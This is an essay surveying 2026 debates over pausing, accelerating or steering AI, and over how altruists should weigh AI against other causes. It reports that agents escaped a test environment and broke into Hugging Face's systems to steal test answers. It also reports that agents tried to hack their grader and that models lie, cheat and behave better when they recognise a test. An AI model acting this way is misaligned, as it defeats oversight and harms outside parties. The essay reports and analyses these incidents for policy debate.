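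Huang and Zuckerberg also have money at stake, and so do some of the people who argue on altruistic grounds. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement, and the company sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says his views are independent. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* questions motives on the other side, asking whether the leading companies' appeals for a slowdown are really a "strategic retreat".

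### Safety through use

The case for speed is much easier to make if catastrophe is unlikely. The best-known argument that it is unlikely is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity, will change the world through a slow process that people can control. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them, which can take decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to notice problems and fix them.

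Narayanan and Kapoor argue against emergency measures, but they do not call for a race. They support regulation, and they want governments to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cyber defences, rather than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. People who want to accelerate AI therefore need additional reasons.

Barnett argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. In his view, a pause would interrupt this learning. He thinks language models are following the same path, since they have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their developers' rules.

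He also wrote in January 2026 that almost nothing supported the idea that models merely pretend to be aligned, except that it was logically possible. That claim was too strong even then, because researchers had already caught models cheating and lying to users. According to Axios, by July OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. None of this proves that a model is hiding a long-term plan. But the break-ins happened during testing, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented them.

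AI companies can also use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) sets out the evidence on whether this is already speeding up progress. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration there. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each further advance costs more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, there may be time to learn from mistakes, but if AI research speeds up sharply, the next version may arrive before anyone has understood what went wrong with the previous one. Scher and colleagues also warn that learning from an accident is impossible if it kills everyone.

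Decker accepts that AI is risky but sees no realistic way for it to kill everyone for at least three years. He argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would destroy itself, because there are nowhere near enough robots to keep its power stations and chip factories running. It would also have to hide its plans from other AI systems for a long time. But governments would need to negotiate and set up inspections before they could stop AI development, and three years is not long for that. Someone who agrees with Decker and opposes pausing in 2026 could still want governments to start preparing now.

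Decker's other objection is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that required certainty would never end. This is a fair criticism of anyone who demands proof. But he adds that people can never prove they understand one another's words either, yet they communicate well enough. A pause could likewise end when the evidence was good enough.

### A chance that may not return

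In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause might permanently prevent superintelligence. wolajacy reworks the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "if no one builds it, everyone dies". On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

The argument depends on how investors behave. According to wolajacy, AI advances because chips get steadily better and companies spend more and more on them. That spending depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. Restarting the boom would be difficult, and only the slow improvement of chips would still drive AI forward.

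Even so, slower progress would eventually reach the same point. If spending stayed flat, the hardware trend that Genewein and colleagues use would still give developers a hundred times as much computing power after about eleven years. wolajacy's two forces also leave out better algorithms, which contribute more each year than either chips or spending in Genewein and colleagues' figures. Progress on algorithms would also slow if funding collapsed, but it would be unlikely to stop.

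Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that humanity would fail to restart AI development for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, also rejects the idea that humanity must build superintelligence now or never. He spent several years trying to build AI as quickly as possible before concluding that alignment would not happen automatically, and he would still consider it a tragedy if humanity never built minds greater than its own.

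Grace is probably right about "never", but restraint can outlast its usefulness by decades, as her example of the strep A vaccines shows. A thirty-year halt would matter little to humanity's distant future if superintelligence came safely afterwards, but most people who are now over fifty would die before it ended.

### Early and gradual

Some people have wanted AGI to come early because they thought that would make it safer. Sam Altman made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay for OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest if AGI arrived soon and progress from there to much stronger systems was slow. If AGI came while chips were still scarce, developers could run fewer copies of it and would take longer to train its successors, so people would have more time to find problems and adapt. If it came later, a large stock of chips would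 already be available.

Starting early avoids a build-up of chips only if the supply of chips grows at its own pace, whatever AI companies do. But progress in AI attracted the money to make more. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres within four years. If Genewein and colleagues' yearly trends had held from early 2023 to early 2026, the computing power that developers could buy would have grown about 53-fold. Better hardware would account for a factor of 3.4 and higher spending for a factor of nearly 16. Racing ahead has therefore created much of the stock of chips that an early start was meant to avoid.

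If factories kept making chips in the meantime, AI capabilities could still rise faster after a wait until 2035 than they would starting in 2026. Altman's argument is now strongest against a pause that stops training but lets companies keep stockpiling hardware. It is much weaker against an agreement that also limits chips.

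## The case for steering: a managed pace and safer technologies first

People who favour steering would decide separately how fast AI advances, which technologies come first and what kinds of AI systems companies build. They would revisit those decisions as they learned more about the danger. People who want a ban and people who want speed both tend to treat AI as one technology moving at one pace.

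By the end of November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed versions of this position, though they had promised to do much less than they proposed.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith argues that the world should build the ability to halt AI development before deciding whether to use it, which he calls "building the brakes". A government could register large data centres, hire people who can judge evidence about safety, and pass a law that lets it refuse permission for a training run. These steps cost far less than a pause. They also take time, so a government that waits for proof of danger may have no way to act on it. Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" is much the same idea, although they are more confident that someone will need to use it.

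Carlsmith thinks a good system of restraint needs both "red-lighting", which halts dangerous work, and "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Without green-lighting, researchers may be unable to study the systems they are supposed to make safe, and governments are less likely to agree to the restraint. He prefers standards that apply at each new level of capability to a single pause followed by a return to racing. Regulators could also adjust the standards. For instance, if secret projects were catching up, holding back approved projects would achieve less, and it might make sense to accept more risk from the approved ones.

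Governments already regulate other industries this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. An AI company could similarly submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system will not cause a catastrophe, to a regulator that develops no AI. Companies would still compete and keep their methods secret from one another.

Rival countries would find this much harder. An inspector judging an American safety case might need to see how the system works, and the United States would assume that a Chinese inspector would pass on the details. Countries can check a halt partly by counting chips, which reveals little about their algorithms. They would therefore find it easier to agree to stop together than to approve each other's next steps, though Carlsmith thinks a system without approvals would be worse policy.

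Conditional restraint also depends on good evidence about danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. In the weakest version, only public pressure would hold developers to this. In stronger versions, companies would agree to pause together, a shared auditor would run the tests, or the law would require both the tests and the pause. All four versions would fail if the tests missed the danger, which could happen because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

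### Protective technologies first

Steering can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, revived Bostrom's idea of differential technological development in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm in Andreessen's manifesto from the previous month, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He also wanted these technologies to work without giving a central authority more power. His examples included air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims.

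This is an attractive strategy for a donor because it needs no treaty. One country can clean the air in its schools whatever its rivals do, and the children will catch fewer colds even if transformative AI is decades away. But fitting filters in millions of buildings takes years, while a criminal can copy software in seconds. Clean air and secure software would also do little against a superintelligence with bad goals. In response to this problem, Buterin, the leading advocate of defensive acceleration, also suggested a way to slow AI in a January 2025 follow-up. Chips would be built so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

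Many AI abilities help both attackers and defenders. AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws, according to a comment by Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. The same agent could help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. Developers cannot speed up only the defensive use, but they can give banks and hospitals access to a new model some weeks before everyone else.

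Funders can also bring forward the uses of AI that would help people manage the transition. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). An AI system that forecasts well could estimate the effects of a proposed law. Others could help negotiators find terms both sides accept, or check that a country is keeping an agreement without exposing its secrets. In biodefence, AI could detect an unfamiliar virus in sewage samples and help design a vaccine against it.

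Funders can often speed up these uses without speeding up AI in general, because a useful product often needs more than a capable model. Suppose general models will be good enough to detect new viruses in 2027, but nobody will have collected the right data or persuaded cities to take samples until 2029. A funder who pays for that work now could gain two years of protection while barely improving the underlying model.

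The best pace also depends on which technologies arrive first. Carlsmith notes that a slowdown is less dangerous if AI tools reduce the danger from disease and war in the meantime, and more dangerous if AI spreads the knowledge needed to make biological weapons faster than defences improve. He is hopeful about using AI to help people coordinate, but points out that restraint is mainly a political problem, so extra AI labour may help less with restraint than with technical research.

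### Tools instead of general agents

People could also decide which kinds of AI to build. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy (it acts independently), high generality (it can handle many kinds of task) and high intelligence (it does them well). He would forgo systems that have all three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans, and build "tool AI" instead.

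A tool can be very capable. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist is intelligent but narrow, and it takes no actions. A self-driving car acts independently but only drives. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but leaves every decision to its user. Aguirre thinks people can govern the risks of these systems as they govern those of other powerful technologies, and that tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines.

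Under Aguirre's plan, governments would measure the computing power that companies use, cap the amount for both training and running a model, and demand stronger safety guarantees from more dangerous systems. They would also impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine the three properties, so a company would pay for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt, which would give companies a financial reason to keep their systems limited. Aguirre does not rule out more independent systems forever, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build them, once scientists know how to do so safely.

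Carlsmith agrees that many useful designs may avoid the worst dangers, but he suspects that giving up general agents would mean losing more than Aguirre hopes. Much of the value of an assistant comes from not having to supervise it. If a scientist has to approve every step of an experiment, the AI can work no faster than the scientist, and a competitor who removes that check gains an advantage. Barnett's doubts about relying on narrow medical systems also apply here.

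A developer can also easily turn a tool into an agent by connecting a chatbot to other software and letting it repeatedly choose its next action. In 2025 Aguirre was mostly asking companies to forgo something they had not built yet. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code it added to its own software (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Companies would now have to give up or restrict systems they rely on every day.

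A prohibition on general agents would therefore be hard to enforce, and complying with it would be expensive. The proposal can still help funders choose between projects. If a narrow system can do nearly all of a job, such as predicting protein shapes, there is little reason to build a more dangerous general agent to do it.

### The Hugging Face incident and the July statement

In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

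*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an investigation that METR published in August and describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The agents were pursuing a high score, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they planned to take power. But they ignored the limits of their task, and more capable agents that behaved the same way could do far more harm. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman paused model training after the incident and later said that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

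Employees of several AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

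The signatories did not commit themselves or their employers to slowing down, nor did they say what should trigger a slowdown, who should order it or when it should end. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them "don't want a pause" but want to have the option. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Sutskever warned that a badly designed system could make things worse.

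Even so, many of the signatories help set the pace of AI development, and they said that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. That belief is convenient for people who would rather not slow down, but it also gives them a reason to support rules that bind everyone.

### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him the danger was close. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

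He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
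- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the promise about evaluators is one that Anthropic can keep by itself, and the evaluators' value to the public depends on what they may reveal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement, though this is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.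 In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations. It also began publishing figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

Agreements between companies may also be illegal. Lawfare explains that American antitrust law prohibits some agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their purpose. A court might see a joint pause that way, because rivals would be deciding together when to bring products to market. This is one reason the plan needs government support.

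On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced systems. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas. He would hold companies responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, a weaker rule than the strict liability Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems.

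Anthropic also slowed down slightly. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The 14-day rule would have little effect at an ordinary pace. If new models arrive every four months, it lengthens the wait for each one by at most 12%. It would matter more in an intelligence explosion, where the time between generations might otherwise shrink towards zero. If each model were twice as capable as the last and did most of the work on its successor, the rule would keep doublings at least two weeks apart. That still allows 26 doublings in a year, which would multiply capability by about 67 million. A rule that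 gave people time to understand each new model would have to be far stricter.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's proposals concern both how capable AI should become and how quickly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that companies measure progress by how well their models predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower score means better predictions.

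Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the right answer rose from 37% to about 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of roughly 50%, but does not know what they will be.

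He wants developers to promise not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible condition for passing it is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out. He expects the current method to become less reliable as models improve, and he expects models to get better at recognising tests. He does not propose a figure for the limit.

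A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over one on computing power, because perplexity falls whether a model improves through chips or algorithms. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers it to a measure of computing alone for this reason. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, which is why Scher and colleagues had to add restrictions on research to their draft treaty. But inspectors need access to a model to check its perplexity, whereas they can count chips from outside a company.

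In *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy. They called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's clearest evidence of restraint is that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. It says the pause put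 it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, finds loss useful for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could game it easily. A limit on loss would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where progress would not count.

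The last problem is the most serious, because it could make models more dangerous. Training that rewards high scores may teach a model to pursue them by any means, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Pachocki's call for "other measurements" partly answers the objection, but those measurements would have to cover reinforcement learning, and he has not said what they should be.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out another difficulty with comparing models by their average loss. Companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, and Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 24. If one company divides the passage into 30 pieces, its model's average loss per piece is 0.8. If the other divides it into 40, the average is 0.6, so its model appears much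 closer to the limit. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

Each company's preferred approach also suits its position. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. A limit on capability stops the leader first and lets others catch up, whereas a waiting period that applies to everyone keeps the companies in roughly the same order. OpenAI has proposed the limit, and Anthropic has adopted the waiting period and criticised OpenAI's yardstick. This is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules themselves, though it does not prove that either is insincere, and Kaplan's technical objections are sound whatever his motives.

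### A licence to race or a slowdown in disguise

Advocates of a stronger slowdown object that steering lets companies go on racing with a clear conscience. Amodei says Anthropic is running a "race to the top", in which it succeeds commercially while acting responsibly and so pushes competitors to copy its safety practices. For example, he says that when candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's success also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and notes that a company can set a good example without being in the lead, as Amodei admits.

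Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and therefore doubts that the industry should police itself. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Amodei now agrees in part. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Until Congress acts, however, most of the limits on these companies are their own promises. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's post, dismisses the company's evolving limits as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

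People who favour speed suspect that a managed pace is simply a slowdown under a more agreeable name. They are largely right, since Amodei says plainly that progress must slow down. If AI could prevent most deaths, the extra two years he mentions would lead to as many preventable deaths under "pacing" as under a pause. The conditions for proceeding could also be as hard to meet as those for lifting a ban. A limit on general capability would hold back medical research too.

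Both objections are strongest against proposals that name no threshold. A company that never says which result would make it stop can always find a reason to continue, and a temporary limit can become permanent if the regulator never says which result would let companies continue. Developers and governments could answer much of both objections by publishing the first limit, the evidence needed to pass it and the name of an outside body that would decide. None of the November proposals does all of this. Any first figure would be partly a guess, because even Pachocki does not know what models will be able to do at the next level. But regulators can revise the figure as they learn more, and without a published one, nobody can tell whether a company has kept its promise.

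## The case that the AI transition is not all that matters

Campaigners for a pause, people who want faster progress and people who want a managed pace usually agree, with good reason, that altruists should try to influence AI. Transformative AI may arrive within years, so even people who care little about the distant future have to take it seriously. It could cure most diseases or kill everyone. Companies and governments are still making the choices that will shape it, and few people are trying to improve those choices, so one more researcher or campaigner may make a real difference. AI will also affect every other problem, so somebody who cares only about poor people, or only about animals, might help them most by working on AI.

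Critics of the view that nearly all altruistic money and work should go to AI give donors very different advice. Some think altruists should stay focused on the AI transition but consider more than the risk that AI kills everyone or takes over. Others think a good deal of effort should go to problems such as malaria and factory farming, or into savings for later generations.

### Nets and hens on short timelines

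Many altruists who work outside AI worry that short timelines make their work nearly useless. An aligned superintelligence might solve the problems they work on, while a misaligned one might make those problems irrelevant by killing everyone. AI might also change the world so much that today's plans stop making sense.

These worries barely weaken the case for malaria nets. A treated net lasts about three years, so one that a donor buys now will have delivered its benefits by the end of 2029. A perfect vaccine that AI invents in 2032 cannot help a child who died of malaria in 2028. Somebody would also have to test, make and deliver the vaccine. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but many patients lost access to them when the United States cut foreign aid in 2025. If AI goes well and people live much longer as a result, saving a child in 2027 does more good than it used to, because the child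 will probably still be alive to benefit.

The chance of disaster lowers the value of nets, but by less than people might expect. Suppose a child saved by a net would normally live another 60 years, and AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone in five years. The child would then live another 49 years on average (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 60), about four fifths of the original 60. At a 90% chance of disaster, the average falls to 10.5 years. Only someone whose estimate of the odds is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's should think nets have lost most of their value.

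Factory farming is a harder case, because many campaigns against it take decades. AI might design a way of growing meat from animal cells at a fraction of the price of farmed meat. Investors could then build many plants at once, and optimists think these could replace most farms within a few years. But shoppers have been slow to accept meat substitutes, and meat companies would use AI too, to run larger farms more cheaply and to lobby against their new rivals. An AI that does what most people want might not oppose factory farming, since most people buy factory-farmed meat today. So campaigners can't assume that AI will end factory farming, whereas a campaign that gets hens out of cages next year spares them suffering whatever happens in the 2030s.

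AI could make work on some other problems more valuable. If it teaches more people how to make biological weapons, controlling sales of the ingredients becomes more useful. If future AI systems take their values from people today, changing how people think about animals could affect far more animals than it otherwise would.

The worry that AI will disrupt other charitable work applies mainly to slow projects. A fifteen-year plan to build rural clinics assumes that incomes, medicine and government will stay roughly as they are, and AI may change all of them. But charities that closed until the changes were over would lose their experienced staff and be unprepared to use the new opportunities. Much work on AI is just as exposed to disruption, because a law about today's models, or a method of monitoring them, may not suit later ones.

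Short timelines are a good reason to prefer quick projects to slow ones within global health or animal welfare, but not to abandon either field.

### Undercutting and outweighing

AI *undercuts* a project if it makes the project less valuable. AI work *outweighs* a project if it does more good with the same money or time, even if the project has lost none of its value. The examples of nets and hens count against the view that AI undercuts everything else, but not against the view that AI work outweighs everything else, for which there is a better argument.

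Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million dollars spent on bed nets used to save 200 lives, but now saves the equivalent of 160 because of the risk from AI. If the same amount spent on AI safety saves 1,000 lives on average, the donor should still fund AI safety, even though nets have kept four fifths of their value.

A defender of nets has to question the 1,000 instead, and can easily do so. Researchers have tested nets in large trials, but nobody has measured how many lives a safety project saves. It could save none, and it could do harm if its findings help companies build powerful AI sooner. An average for the whole field is also a poor guide to any one project. An excellent malaria charity may do more good than a mediocre AI institute, even if the best AI projects do more good than either. People also have different skills, so someone who has spent ten years negotiating with egg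 producers may achieve more by continuing than by starting as a beginner in AI policy.

But an uncertain figure can be too low as well as too high. These doubts are a reason to compare projects one at a time, and a donor who does so carefully may well find that the best AI projects rank above the alternatives.

### Futures that fall short

William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, thinks the AI transition should be a major focus of the movement, but that people working on it have taken too narrow a view. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he distinguishes the goal of *surviving*, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, from that of *flourishing*, which means making the future better if humanity survives.

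MacAskill thinks that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that its future would then be less than 10% as good as the best it could achieve. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best future (0.2 × 0.1). Making the futures in which humanity survives as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of those futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

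If S is the chance of survival and F is the quality of the future given survival, solving Surviving gains (1 − S)F and solving Flourishing gains S(1 − F). Flourishing offers more whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill's conclusion depends on F being low, and nobody can measure F. He suspects that the best futures would be far better than the utopias people usually imagine, which tend to be today's world without its most obvious faults. Somebody who thinks a peaceful, rich and free world would be 90% as good as possible gets a gain of 18% from solving Surviving and 8% from solving Flourishing.

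The comparison is also between complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody has either. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that Flourishing may be much harder to make progress on. On his figures, if a year of work on Surviving removes 1% of the risk, a year of work on Flourishing has to close about 0.03% of its gap to do as much good. Closing even that much would require people to know which changes are improvements and to make them last.

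MacAskill therefore disagrees with Bostrom, whose "Maxipok" principle makes reducing existential risk the sole priority for anyone who counts all future lives equally. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, argues that this exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless, but that they are not. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, because a future that permanently lost 90% of its potential could count as an existential disaster under Bostrom's own definition. In practice, though, work on existential risk has mostly focused on extinction and AI takeover.

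In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill applies this view to the effective altruism movement. He proposes a "third way", in which the movement keeps its existing causes and also makes it a mission to help the whole AI transition go well. The other two paths are for the AI safety field to replace effective altruism, as some people expect, or for effective altruists to return to global health and animal welfare, as others want.

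One cause he would add is the concentration of power. A coup today needs soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part, but a small group with loyal AI systems could do without them. Another is AI welfare, because companies may create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether the systems can suffer. He also wants people to work on the character that developers give their models, on AI that persuades or misleads the public, and on tools that help people reason. Moral reflection matters because people in the past were confidently wrong about a great deal, and people today could build their own mistakes into powerful AI.

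MacAskill would like about 15% of the movement's people to work mainly on these newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He thinks they would generally do more good there than as additional technical safety researchers. But few organisations exist to employ them, so he expects most people to start elsewhere and switch later. He admits he is unusually enthusiastic about these causes, which he researches himself.

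The third way mostly shifts effort from one kind of work on the AI transition to another. An alignment researcher who accepts it might switch to preventing coups, but the comparison of Surviving with Flourishing gives them no reason to switch to malaria work.

### How much the transition will settle

MacAskill's case depends on today's choices having very long-lasting effects. If later generations can undo what people decide during the transition, better decisions do only temporary good. He argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could make lock-in possible.

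In the past, rulers lost control of the future because they died, their successors disagreed with them or rivals overthrew them. MacAskill describes how a dominant country or alliance could escape these limits:

1. It writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it.
2. It gives that AGI authority over the army and police, which by then consist of robots and other AI systems.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
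4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working versions have not drifted from their purpose.

The constitution could then stay in force indefinitely. A ruling group would not need all of this at the start. If it could secure its power for ten years, it could use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He is not confident that lock-in will happen, but he expects events this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the future will be.

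Each step could fail. Developers would have to give an AGI a precise goal and be sure it would keep that goal forever, though they cannot yet reliably control much weaker systems. One country or alliance would have to become dominant, or several would have to agree on what to enforce. If rivals remained, competition might keep changing people's values, because a group that spent its resources on its ideals could lose to one that spent them on growth. A dictator could also change their mind, though MacAskill points out that dictators can avoid hearing opposing views.

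People who reject lock-in can't easily make an exception for AI takeover. If they think it would be bad for the distant future if AI systems took over and built the kind of civilisation that Barnett describes, they are predicting that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill argues that someone willing to predict that has little reason to refuse to compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. So a person who thinks that most effects wash out should also doubt the *long-term* case for preventing takeover, though the case for protecting people alive today would remain.

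The transition may also be slow and uneven. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, but that some fields would advance faster than others. AI can do mathematics without waiting for experiments, but new drugs have to go through human trials, and an ideal study of how diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years. He expected governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies because of concerns about data privacy, procurement and legitimacy.

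During such a decade people would still fall ill and farmers would still keep hens in cages, so an uneven transition is a reason to keep working on some problems outside AI. An uneven transition is also a reason to work more on the transition itself, because institutions would have to cope with technology that changes faster than they do. For example, if the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

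People have overestimated before how much one technology would determine the future. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single government controlling all the major weapons. None of this had happened by 2000. Russell was right that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but they didn't decide everything, and the people who spent those decades eradicating smallpox used their time well. One failed forecast proves little about AI, which, unlike a bomb, can do research and make plans.

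A donor can't rely fully on both the third way and doubts about lock-in. If lock-in is likely, preventing a bad one may be among the most important work there is. If it is unlikely, less depends on the transition, so causes with quick benefits look better by comparison.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that this is probably false if it means people today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measured influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount directly instead of investing it for later.

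His main argument uses base rates. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, a trillion trillion (10²⁴) people may still be born. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is then 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the person is in that group than if they are not, whereas a barely statistically significant result from a well-run trial provides a ratio of about three.

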